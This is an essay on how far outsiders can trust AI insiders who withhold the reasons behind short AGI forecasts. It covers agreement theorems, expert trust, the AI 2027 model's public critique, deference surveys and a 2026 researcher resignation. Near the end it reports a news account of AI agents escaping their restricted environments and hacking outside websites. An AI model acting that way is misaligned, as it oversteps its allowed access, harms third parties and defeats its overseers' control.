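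*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) uses an equivalent example and investigates when agreement can be trusted. The two coins are complements, meaning that each piece of information is more useful to someone who already has the other. Here, one coin alone is useless, but both together give the answer. The paper proves that if the pieces are instead substitutes, so that each is less useful to someone who has the other, then people who nearly agree are also close to the answer they would reach by pooling everything they know. This condition has to hold throughout the conversation, including after each person has learned part of what the other knows.

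Some pieces of evidence about AI timelines are probably substitutes, so someone who has seen one chart of growing computing power learns less from another. But Vaniver's case for secrecy concerned technologies X and Y that might work well together, and evidence about them could be complementary. Suppose one laboratory knows that X works, another knows that Y works, and neither fact means much alone. Both laboratories may honestly forecast that AGI is far off, and their agreement would reassure an outsider, although their combined knowledge points to AGI being near. The opposite error is also possible. An insider may be excited about combining X and Y while an outsider knows of a hidden flaw in Y, and comparing their forecast dates won't necessarily reveal the flaw.

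Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also proved that failures like the two coins are rare in a mathematical sense. The review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* explains this with dice. Two people each roll a fair die in private, and both put the chance of a match at one in six, so they learn nothing from each other's estimates, just like Alice and Bob. But if the dice are slightly uneven, with chances ranging from 16.4% to 17.0% across the six faces, each person's estimate depends on what they rolled, and saying "17.0%" reveals the number on the die.

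This fix works only if people report tiny differences accurately and know exactly how to interpret them. If they rounded to the nearest percent, most of the faces would become indistinguishable. AI forecasters often say only "probably" or "within 20 years", which is much coarser rounding. So cases that are rare for ideal reasoners could be common in practice.

An onlooker also can't learn much by watching a forecaster and a skeptic repeat themselves. In their 1982 paper, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two rational people can announce the same conflicting probabilities for any given number of rounds and then suddenly agree. Their 2023 paper, *Rational Dialogues*, proves that any finite exchange of probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people, as long as nobody claims certainty. In one example, two people both say 1/4 several times and then both jump to 3/4. Apparent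 stubbornness is therefore poor evidence that either side is reasoning badly.

### Goldman's five sources

Most people who hear an AI warning are laypeople facing experts who disagree, not ideal reasoners exchanging exact numbers. Goldman asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another, and listed five sources of evidence. Withholding the reasons affects some of these sources much more than others.

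| Source of evidence | What withholding removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The main argument, and the speaker's answers to objections | Arguments from public evidence |
| Agreement among experts | Agreement from people who have examined the reasons | Agreement from people who reached the same view in other ways |
| Appraisal by other experts | Any judgment of this particular argument | Degrees, positions and general reputation |
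| Interests and biases | Very little | Who employs the speaker, and what the speaker gains from belief |
| Track record | Very little, if earlier forecasts were public | How those forecasts turned out |

Laypeople may lose less than it seems when an argument is withheld, because many couldn't have judged it anyway. Goldman pointed out that experts' arguments rely heavily on statements that outsiders can't check. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, likewise treats it as extremely unpromising for laypeople to settle an issue for themselves when trained experts disagree.

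But Goldman also described an indirect way to use an argument. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, a layperson who can't judge the answers may still reasonably infer that the first expert knows more. The inference isn't conclusive, and Goldman warned against being too impressed by quick and smooth replies, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much. Secrecy weakens even this test, because an insider who responds to an objection with "I have an answer, but I can't tell you" might have an excellent answer or none.

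The main harm of secrecy is that it keeps other experts from checking the argument. Laypeople usually trust an argument because experts have looked for mistakes in it and found none. If the argument is secret, even a hundred professors who agree with its conclusion have not tested it. They may still have good reasons of their own, and a listener who can rely on those has less need of the secret argument.

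The philosopher John Hardwig held that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman disagreed, because someone who lacks the expert's reasons can still have evidence that those reasons are good. When an insider withholds an argument, listeners have to get this evidence mainly from the speaker's credentials, interests and record. These can justify some trust, but they concern the speaker in general, and an excellent researcher with an excellent record can still have a bad argument in a particular case.

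Goldman's discussion of witnesses suggests that a listener can also check whether a speaker was able to observe what they describe. If you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed while someone nearby describes the color and make of each passing car, it is reasonable to believe the descriptions until you open your eyes and find that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A juror can similarly ask whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Listeners can often establish whether an insider had access to the alleged evidence, even if they can't see it themselves.

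### Christiano's rule

In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's account, Paul Christiano said that people trying to work out what is true should rely mostly on public information and not give much weight to supposed secrets. This advice suits the case Taylor described, because outsiders could not tell how much evidence the organization had, whether different people were relying on the same evidence, or how many organizations would have said the same thing regardless.

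Listeners also have a reason to follow the rule as a policy. If they readily believed people who claimed to have secret reasons, more people would make that claim, including people with poor reasons. False claims would become more common, so each claim would be weaker evidence. A listener who gives secrets little weight does less to encourage this, but is also less likely to believe insiders who have good secret evidence.

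The rule works badly when an insider clearly knows more. Suppose Fermi had kept his graphite measurement secret but told a neutral physicist that graphite would work in a reactor. The physicist would have been foolish to prefer whatever the public journals suggested, because Fermi was a leading expert who had the equipment and had just made the measurement.

An engineer who has spent a month using an unreleased model is better placed than outsiders to report what it can do. But any date the engineer gives for AGI is a forecast. It depends on what the engineer's observations imply, and outsiders may be just as good at judging that.

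Another example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an engineer reports that an unreleased model can do a month of a researcher's work unaided. The listener previously gave this a 10% chance, and thinks an engineer would have a 60% chance of reporting it if it were true but only a 2% chance if it weren't, because such a claim is hard to get wrong and awkward to make up. After the report, the listener should give a 77% chance that the model can do this. Suppose the listener also thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving within five years if the model can do this, and a 7% chance if it can't. The report then raises their AGI forecast from about 10% to about 32%. The listener can reasonably believe most of what the engineer says about the model and still think AGI within five years is unlikely, even if the engineer is certain it will arrive by then.

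Christiano's rule suits secret arguments better than secret observations. Listeners should ask an insider to separate the two, because the insider's word may justify a good deal of belief in an observation but not in the forecast based on it.

It can also make sense to act on a warning that is probably wrong. Suppose a precaution costs $20 million and would prevent $100 million of harm if AGI arrives within five years. On average, it is worth buying if the chance of AGI arriving in that time is above 20%. The listener who moved from 10% to 25% should buy it, despite still thinking the warning is probably wrong. The listener who moved only to 13%, because they thought half of all insiders would say the same thing regardless, should not.

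If the precaution cost only $5 million, it would have been worth buying at the listener's original estimate of 10%. Public information would then be enough to justify it, whether or not the listener believed the insider. A secret should change what a listener does only if it moves their estimate across the point where the action becomes worthwhile. People who want society to prepare for AGI can often make their case from public information alone.

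This reasoning becomes dangerous when the possible harm is enormous. If the warning is about human extinction, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost any precaution, and anyone could demand one by claiming secret reasons. But drastic precautions can do enormous harm too. A government that believes AGI is near might try to build it first, which is the kind of race Taylor feared. Someone else could also claim secret reasons to think the precaution would be disastrous. A listener who can't examine either set of reasons and finds both speakers equally credible has no more reason to act than before they spoke.

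The listener may do better to pay for a review of the secret argument before deciding. At a 25% probability, buying the $20 million precaution gains the listener $5 million on average. Suppose a trusted reviewer could examine the argument first, and would be as good at finding mistakes as the critics in the earlier example. The argument would survive 35% of the time, and the listener would buy the precaution only if it did. The average gain would rise to $13 million, so the listener should be willing to pay up to $8 million for the review.

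## What is lost when others cannot check the reasoning?

Keeping the reasons for a forecast secret affects everyone working on the same question, not just the listener deciding whether to believe it. In the 2019 discussion of Taylor's account, Richard Ngo said that secrecy makes researchers more likely to be wrong, leads them to waste effort rederiving arguments that others already have, makes common knowledge harder to build, and damages their field's credibility with outsiders.

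Mistakes last longer when fewer people look for them. Suppose each careful reader has a 5% chance of noticing a particular mistake. If they work independently, three colleagues will find it 14% of the time, and 100 readers will find it 99% of the time. The colleagues will probably do worse, because they often share the assumption that caused the mistake.

Researchers waste effort because they can't build on an argument they haven't seen. A newcomer who wants to know whether AGI could arrive by 2030 has to start from public data, and may spend months reaching a point that someone else passed years ago. Even then, the newcomer can't tell whether the result adds evidence, because it may be the secret argument rather than a different one for the same date.

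People can also agree about a danger without knowing that they agree. Suppose two AI companies each have private reasons to think that AGI is near and that both should slow down, but neither wants to slow down alone. If there were a well-known published argument, each could assume that the other had read it and was assuming the same about them. If their reasons are private, each may conclude that its rival sees no danger and carry on, resulting in the kind of race Taylor feared.

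Outsiders lose confidence because someone with a good secret argument gives them the same answer as someone with no argument. This had become a problem inside the field too by December 2024, when Kaj Sotala, who had written about the risks of AI for years, asked on LessWrong for the strongest arguments for very short timelines. Sotala had often seen people say "I'm not going to explain" or point out that people at AI companies believed in such timelines. Company staff may well know more than the public, but readers have to guess what the staff have seen.

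### What critics found in AI 2027

Four months later, in April 2025, a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project published a much more detailed public argument. *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. The project also published the timeline model behind the story, including its code, and offered to pay people for useful criticism.

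The model forecast when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two versions used the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and estimated when it would be long enough for a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, while Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough.

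In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a critique almost as long as the model's own write-up. Much of it concerned a curve to which the forecasters had given nearly half of their probability. On this curve the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is therefore limited:

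4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user changed that value in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and reran the simulation, and the most common arrival date for a superhuman coder was still in mid-2026.

The forecasters' choice of threshold also matters surprisingly little on this curve. With a month counted as 167 working hours, Lifland's threshold is 80 times as high as Jurkovic's, but the horizon grows from the lower threshold to the higher one in less than eight months. If each doubling kept taking 4.5 months, that would take more than two years.

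Another fault was in how the model estimated the effect of AI tools on the speed of AI research. A value of 1 means that the tools make no difference. The forecasters used about 1.1 for 2025 and a formula that made the value grow as AI improved. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it gave about 0.6 for 2022, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down at the time. Jurkovic had estimated that recent tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%.

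Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, and the argument continued for months. Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025), thanked titotal for finding several mistakes but rejected most of the criticism. (Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the project.)

| What titotal found | How the forecasters responded |
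|---|---|
| The speed-up formula gave implausible values for the past | Agreed that it was a bug and fixed it |
| The "exponential" case also grew faster than exponentially once the model added AI's help with research | Agreed to explain this more clearly |
| A curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, played no part in the simulation, which used the forecasters' own estimates | Defended using judgment, but agreed that the write-up should have made this clear |
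| The write-up took shorter delays before release as a sign of accelerating progress, but they would make progress look faster than it was | Dropped the argument |
| A widely shared graph did not come from the model | Agreed that it was unrepresentative and apologized |
| The faster-than-exponential curve had little support | Agreed that the case for it was underdeveloped, but later wanted to give such growth more weight |

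Fixing the bug moved the median date for a superhuman coder back by about nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, found further problems, and the project paid both critics $500. Together, all the corrections, including minor ones by the forecasters themselves, moved the median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's settings. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland first replied that titotal's points would not significantly move the forecasters' overall median, but later edited the reply to say that they plausibly could.

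The two sides didn't settle their disagreement about the curve. Lifland argued that an AI much more capable than people would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do every task a person could, however long. Exponential growth would never reach an infinite horizon. Lifland also thought that doubling the horizon should become easier at long horizons, because very long tasks mostly need the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes.

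In reply, titotal pointed out that with typical settings, an AI following the curve would eventually go from tasks of 1,000 work-years to tasks of 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. New computing power, data or staff could hardly explain such a fast jump.

Part of the wider disagreement was about the meaning of "time horizon." Lifland found that some people were using it to mean a task's inherent difficulty, such as how many steps it has, instead of how long the task takes a person. An infinite horizon sounds absurd as a measure of difficulty, since some tasks will be too hard for any AI, but it is easier to accept if it only means that an AI can do everything people can. People would probably not have discovered this misunderstanding if they had only compared their forecast dates.

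The critic, titotal, also made mistakes. Titotal initially accused the forecasters of leaving an important parameter out of their write-up and called this a falsehood, but later found the parameter in one of their tables and apologized.

### What secrecy would have prevented

If the project had published only its dates, titotal could have argued that they were too early, but could not have found any of the faults in the table. The Reddit user would have had no code to run, and Johnson might have had a competing forecast but nothing to correct.

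Colleagues might have found some of the faults in private. The project reported that hundreds of people, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text of *AI 2027*, although some saw only parts. The bug in the code behind one of the appendices remained after these reviews, but reviewing a story is different from testing code, so this is weak evidence of how well a private technical review would have worked.

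Publishing a model doesn't guarantee that readers will find its mistakes either. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another outsider described trying out the simulation code and setting the chance of faster-than-exponential growth to almost zero because it looked suspicious. The outsider still missed how strange the curve was and many of the other problems titotal found. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz joked that the way to get thoughtful criticism is to post the wrong answer at length on the internet, but it also takes a critic willing to give up a lot of spare time.

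Publication revealed how much of the forecast was judgment. METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal fitted two curves to it about equally well. One gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. One reader concluded that if forecasters choose both the curve and its settings by intuition, they might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland thought the model was more useful than that, but agreed that its many adjustable settings were a reason to distrust it. Someone told only that the project had a detailed secret model might have imagined something much more rigorous.

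It's too early to know whether the corrections made the forecast more accurate, because August 2027 is still in the future. The original date could turn out to be better than the corrected one if its errors cancel out. Forecasts by the same people have also moved earlier since then. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) used a slightly different milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), their timelines had become slightly shorter again.

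Readers could at least see why the forecast dates moved. Much of the change in 2025 came from mistakes in the model, while the forecasters attributed the changes in 2026 largely to new evidence about AI. If an organization that withholds its reasoning moves its forecast by two years, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a mistake or responded to new evidence.

People misread the forecasts despite the project's openness. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, compared the project's old most likely year with its newer medians. This tends to exaggerate a delay, because the most likely year in a forecast like this usually comes before the median. The project admitted that it hadn't displayed the comparable figures very prominently, but because it had published them, it could show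 where the newspapers had gone wrong.

### How many independent forecasts are there?

Very few people examine a timeline model as closely as titotal did. Most adopt a date from someone they trust, which is reasonable if they have no time to do the work themselves. The problem comes when they repeat it without saying where they got it. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Clarke suspected that people were treating one another's timelines as independent when all of their knowledge came from the same ten or so people. That would make them too confident, just as it would be a mistake to count two insiders who attended the same briefing as much more than one source. Groups of friends could also settle on similar dates without good reason.

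A commenter on Clarke's post recalled being told by more than a dozen people in 2018 that AI would soon pass a certain threshold, though the commenter had forgotten which one. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted believed it. The commenter spoke to a couple of those trusted people, who had also heard it from others, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI company DeepMind. The prediction came true about a year later. Hassabis may have had excellent reasons, but the dozen people who repeated the prediction added little to them, and almost none could or would explain it.

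In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where people often discuss AI risk, named the three sources they deferred to most on AI timelines. *Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke and McCaffary, 2023) reports that the two most common answers were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, each named at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Weighting the answers by rank changed the order a little but not the overall pattern.

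Even these five people may represent only about three lines of argument. Clarke and McCaffary grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together because their views relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They put Yudkowsky in a MIRI group and Kokotajlo in a group of his own.

The survey can't show how much AI safety researchers as a whole defer. Anyone could answer it, and people who had worked out their own timelines may have been more eager to respond. Respondents named those they deferred to but were not asked how much weight they gave each one, and they had to decide for themselves how much study makes a borrowed view their own. The survey took place just before ChatGPT's release, so people may now defer to quite different sources.

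Respondents may also have overstated their independence. Some commenters pointed out that this community admires people who have their own view, so people might avoid admitting, even to themselves, that they don't have one. One person who discussed the results said that Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates strongly affected views that felt like their own. According to a commenter on Clarke's post, someone who hears that AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason may think they have accepted the reason when they have really accepted the speaker's authority.

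Cotra had published a long report explaining her forecast, so people defer even when the reasons are public. But they can benefit when other readers check those reasons. After titotal found the bug in the AI 2027 model, for instance, someone who had adopted its date could learn that the date had changed, and why. When the reasoning is secret, people who defer have to wait for the forecaster to find the mistake and decide to announce it.

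Readers can also excuse gaps in an argument by assuming that the author is keeping something secret. One reader of *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* noticed that Lifland and Kokotajlo had given little justification for treating planning as a single skill that improves smoothly. The reader thought harder tasks might need different kinds of abilities, but suggested that the gap "might just be because of infohazard reasons in which case, fair enough." Lifland and Kokotajlo had listed transparency about their reasoning among their motives for publishing. If readers excuse gaps this easily, an author who has merely forgotten a step will hear fewer objections.

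### Mistakes inside the secret circle

People who share a secret can criticize one another's reasoning, but only using what the group knows. As Vaniver conceded, they may all be unaware that someone outside has already tried combining X and Y. British allies pointed out to the American atomic bomb program that it needed fast neutrons, but a group that shares its reasons with nobody can't be corrected this way.

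Some groups also keep secrets from their own members. In a 2021 account of working at MIRI, Jessica Taylor wrote that a rule barred researchers from asking each other what they were working on. A rule like this creates the problems Ngo describes within the organization itself. Two colleagues may work on the same problem without knowing it, or one may spend months on an approach that the other has already abandoned.

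Several readers of Taylor's account thought such secrecy was crazy or psychologically harmful. One commenter replied that it was completely normal in military and intelligence work. People with security clearances often can't discuss projects with members of their own small group, and sometimes can't admit that a project exists. The commenter didn't know how MIRI had applied its rule, but thought the practices described could be reasonable if the information really needed protection.

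Taylor agreed that some secrecy between colleagues could be reasonable, including secrecy about which techniques a team was combining. But Taylor argued that this rule hid only who was working on a secret project, and that knowing this would barely help anyone trying to work out the ideas. A spy would learn more from reading AI papers. Researchers could instead say that they were on a secret project without saying which one. Because the rule served its stated purpose so badly, Taylor suspected that it really served to control people by isolating them, perhaps without anyone intending this.

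Another commenter offered the more innocent explanation that some researchers might have preferred to say nothing about their work because it was easier than keeping track of what they could safely say. Taylor replied that the rule had been compulsory.

That answer doesn't rule out the innocent explanation, because managers can also prefer a simple rule to a precise one. Taylor's alternative would probably have been better, but a badly designed rule is only weak evidence of a wish to control people. Military work shows that organizations can function with strict internal secrecy, but the comparison is limited because a team building a known type of aircraft has a much better idea of who needs to know what than researchers trying to work out the basic theory of a new field.

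The rule is also hard to reconcile with Soares's 2018 argument that closed research let people take worrying ideas to their colleagues first. A researcher who doesn't know what others are working on will find it harder to choose which colleague to tell.

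## Does secrecy show a motive to exaggerate?

Taylor suspected that MIRI's secrecy rule had a hidden purpose. This suspicion resembles the argument about forecasts in the 2019 account. Taylor thought people working on AI were under steady pressure to say that AGI was close.

Part of the pressure comes from money. A funder has more reason to pay for a project that will succeed in ten years than for one that will take sixty, so a leader who needs money has a reason to believe the project will take ten. In 2009, for example, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said a simulation of the human brain was possible within a decade. The European Union later backed his Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain.

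People also use fear of a rival's lead to justify spending, as they did when Americans worried about a Soviet "missile gap". In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year attempt to build intelligent computers. American researchers cited the project to argue for more AI funding at home, but the project ended without reaching its main goals.

Taylor also thought the field discouraged its critics, and gave as evidence the hostile replies that one critic's work had received on Twitter.

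If these pressures are real, a listener should discount each warning more heavily, but the pressures don't make any particular forecast wrong. An organization that wanted money to prepare for AGI would want it just as much if AGI were near.

The pressures also don't explain why the organization in Taylor's account kept its reasons secret. A forecaster who is exaggerating has a motive to hide the evidence, but so does one who has found a dangerous recipe. Secrecy matters more after a forecast is made, because critics corrected the AI 2027 model but can't correct an exaggeration if the reasoning behind it is secret.

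### Pressure in both directions

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who takes the risks of AI seriously, replied to Taylor in 2019 that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias toward long timelines. He compared Taylor's argument to an essay that calls the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertising lead people to support it. Those influences exist, but the Republican Party benefits from similar ones, so an essay that examines only one party can't show which party's supporters are more biased.

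A few good examples of pressure toward short timelines can be weak evidence that the field leans that way overall. Suppose a determined essayist could find three such examples 95% of the time if the field did lean that way, and 80% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, finding them would raise a reader's belief in an overall lean from 50% to only 54%.

Taylor answered that an equally good essay about the opposite bias would have required lying. Taylor added that courts don't refuse to hear a case because a lawyer could argue for anything, since some cases are stronger than others. This is a fair defense of writing about one bias at a time, but a court also hears from the other side before it decides.

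Some evidence points the other way. The hosts of the 2018 private talk about short timelines hid a belief that, on Taylor's argument, they would be expected to exaggerate. Politicians also had reason for caution. Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that for years they could not claim AI could cause human extinction without risking their careers. Alexander's reply therefore rebuts the conclusion that the field leans toward short timelines overall, but it does not rebut Taylor's individual examples.

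Alexander also objected to the words "scam", "lie" and "dupe", and soon wrote an essay called *Against Lie Inflation*. He argued that if "lie" includes honest bias, people lose a useful word for knowingly saying something false.

Different evidence bears on whether a speaker is lying or honestly biased. A liar knows that the secret evidence is missing or weak, and a colleague or a leaked document might reveal that knowledge. Nothing similar would expose someone with an honest bias, who may have real evidence and overrate it. Giving up money is good evidence that a speaker isn't lying for profit, but people also make sacrifices for beliefs they reached by bad reasoning.

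### What can a listener infer from silence?

Economists have studied a simpler version of this problem, in which people decide whether to reveal what they know. Suppose each speaker has evidence with a strength from 0 to 100, with every strength equally likely. Speakers want listeners to rate their evidence as highly as possible. They can show it or hide it but can't fake it, and listeners correctly judge any evidence they see.

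If everyone is free to show their evidence, nobody can gain by hiding it. If the strength of evidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100, listeners might begin by rating silent speakers at the average, 50. Speakers with evidence above 50 would then do better to show it, which leaves only weaker evidence hidden, with an average of 25. Now everyone above 25 should show theirs, and so on, until listeners rate silence at zero. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981, about sellers who know more than buyers about the quality of their goods.

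On this reasoning, Taylor's colleague was right to assume the worst. But the reasoning holds only if listeners know that the speaker could have shown the evidence. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that investors often can't tell whether a company's managers are hiding bad news or have no news. The same problem arises if a contract or a real hazard keeps some speakers from publishing, because listeners can't tell them from speakers who are withholding weak evidence.

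Suppose that a share *p* of speakers can't publish, and that this has nothing to do with the strength of their evidence. Everyone else shows their evidence if it is stronger than the rating *s* that listeners give to silence. The silent group then contains all the barred speakers, whose average is 50, and the free speakers below *s*, whose average is *s*/2. For listeners to be right on average, *s* must equal the average of the whole silent group:

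s = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (s/100) × (s/2)] / [p + (1 − p) × (s/100)]

The solution is:

s = 100 × √p / (1 + √p)

If half of the speakers can't publish, listeners rate a silent speaker's evidence at about 41. If only a tenth can't, they rate it at about 24, because a silent speaker is then more likely to be hiding weak evidence.

Suppose that Alice, the researcher who can't explain a danger without revealing it, has evidence of 90. Listeners will rate it at 41 or 24, although she has done nothing wrong. This supports the objection by dxu, the commenter who invented Alice, that suspicion punishes honest people for keeping dangerous secrets.

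It also supports dxu's worry that Alice might avoid such research. When half of the speakers can't publish, someone who is free to publish can expect an average rating of 59, because they can show strong evidence and hide weak evidence, while someone who has to keep everything secret gets 41. A researcher who wants to be believed therefore has a reason to choose a harmless subject over a dangerous one before learning anything about either.

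Listeners can't solve this by rating silent speakers generously. If they gave every silent speaker the 90 that Alice deserves, free speakers with evidence below 90 would stay silent too. About 95% of speakers would then be silent, and their evidence would average only 48. Listeners would rate Alice fairly but greatly overrate most of the others.

### If the best evidence is the most dangerous

In the model so far, strong and weak evidence are equally likely to be secret. Vaniver's example of technologies X and Y suggests that strong evidence is more likely to be secret, because a method that works is both better evidence that AGI is near and more dangerous to publish.

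Suppose instead that a speaker's chance of being unable to publish equals the strength of their evidence, so it is 90% for someone at 90 and 10% for someone at 10. Half of all speakers still can't publish, but the rating of silence rises from 41 to 48. In a more extreme version, everyone above 80 has to stay silent and everyone else is free to choose.

| Who can't publish | Rating of silence | Chance that a silent speaker's evidence is above 80 |
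|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% |
| A tenth of speakers, at random | 24 | 6% |
| Half of speakers, at random | 41 | 14% |
| Half of speakers, with the chance equal to the strength of the evidence | 48 | 21% |
| Everyone above 80 and nobody else | 43 | 32% |

Before anyone decides whether to publish, 20% of speakers have evidence rated above 80. When the chance of having to stay silent rises with the strength of the evidence, that share is almost the same among silent speakers. In the extreme version, the share is higher, although silent speakers' average rating is still only 43. That average is a poor summary of the group, because every silent speaker's evidence is rated either above 80 or below 43.

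For a listener deciding on a precaution, the chance that the withheld evidence is very strong may matter more than its average strength. But the speaker is also asking the listener to accept that stronger evidence is more dangerous to share. Beren's experience of "dangerous" ideas that turned out to be several years old suggests that this link is often weak.

Alice could improve her position by proving that she can't publish, for example by showing the contract that forbids it. Listeners would no longer confuse her with people who are hiding weak evidence. They would rate her at 50 if secrecy were random, and at 67 if stronger evidence were more likely to be secret. She would still fall short of 90, because proof that she can't publish reveals little about what she knows.

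The model leaves out honest bias. Its speakers know how strong their evidence is, and those who are free to publish it withhold it only to get a better rating. A biased speaker who overrates weak evidence might publish it, and critics would then expose the mistake. But a speaker who also overrates the danger of publishing would withhold weak evidence for what they sincerely think is a good reason, and questioning their honesty would not reveal that the evidence is weak.

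### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The argument about motives reached a much larger audience in September 2026. On September 8, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after three years of AI research there and at its competitor OpenAI. He wrote on X that both companies were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence" and "gambling with our lives."

Coxon anticipated the charge of self-interest. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon claimed in the post that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Coxon also reported that many executives and senior researchers softened their language for the press but expressed fear in private. If so, company leaders understate their worries in public, which is the opposite of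 what Taylor's argument predicts.

Some colleagues confirmed Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. Two other Anthropic safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon, and Benton called the account "broadly accurate." These replies are good evidence of what some people at Anthropic believed, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since the three work at the same company and may rely on the same information.

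Within two days the post had more than 150 million views. Lichtenberg compared this with the 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and the roughly one million for Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The difference is weak evidence of who was right. Coxon wrote after public opinion had turned against data centers, so more people were ready to listen. Lichtenberg also described an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for when a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with a true warning as with a false one.

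Coxon had less to gain than most insiders. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), Coxon said he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. Someone running a marketing stunt would probably have waited for the shares to vest. Coxon could still have wanted attention, or picked up a mistaken belief from colleagues during three years in the industry, but he seems unlikely to have lied for money.

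### The sales-pitch charge

Critics called such warnings advertising before Coxon resigned. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* pointed out that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then raise tens of billions of dollars. The timing is suggestive, but investors could also judge the companies by their products and revenue, so the fundraising doesn't show that the warnings worked as advertising.

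After the resignation, many critics used the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. Their accusations differ a good deal:

- Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argued that a warning can be alarm and advertisement at once. In Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, the pitch is that an AI able to end civilization "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio thought the warnings helped to sell AI whether or not anyone intended it.
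- Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. Seymour argued that the extinction story serves as a reason to build AI, because people who think themselves conscientious conclude that they must build it before someone worse does.
- Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suggested that the American AI companies would like to stop fighting one another and get protection from China, and that warnings of danger could help them do it.
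- Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an essay for the campaign group Pull the Plug, complained that Coxon had given little detail about how AI would kill everyone and no evidence that it would.

Jones's complaint is the closest to the problem of withheld reasons. It is hard to document what colleagues say in private without exposing them, so the lack of evidence for that part isn't suspicious. But Coxon could explain the route to extinction without naming anyone. Two days after the resignation, the headline *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026) presented Coxon as doing this in an interview. Explaining how extinction could happen would still not show that it probably will by 2030.

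Jones also cited the industry's failed predictions, such as Bill Gates's 2004 promise to end spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of people on Mars. Other people made these predictions about other subjects, so they are very weak evidence about Coxon. Jones added that the dangers people had warned of from AI itself, including loss of control, had not materialized. By October 2026, that claim was too sweeping. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described how leading companies' AI agents had recently hacked into outside websites after escaping the restricted environments meant to contain them. This was a small-scale loss of control, far less serious than extinction.

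Jones called the existential threat "very real", citing the risks of rogue AI building biological weapons or attacking infrastructure. But Jones worried mainly that exaggeration and secrecy leave the public unable to tell which warnings to take seriously.

### Are people outside the companies as worried?

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), Scott Alexander gave three reasons to reject the idea that the warnings were a scheme to enrich AI companies. One was that experts with no stake in the companies were just as worried.

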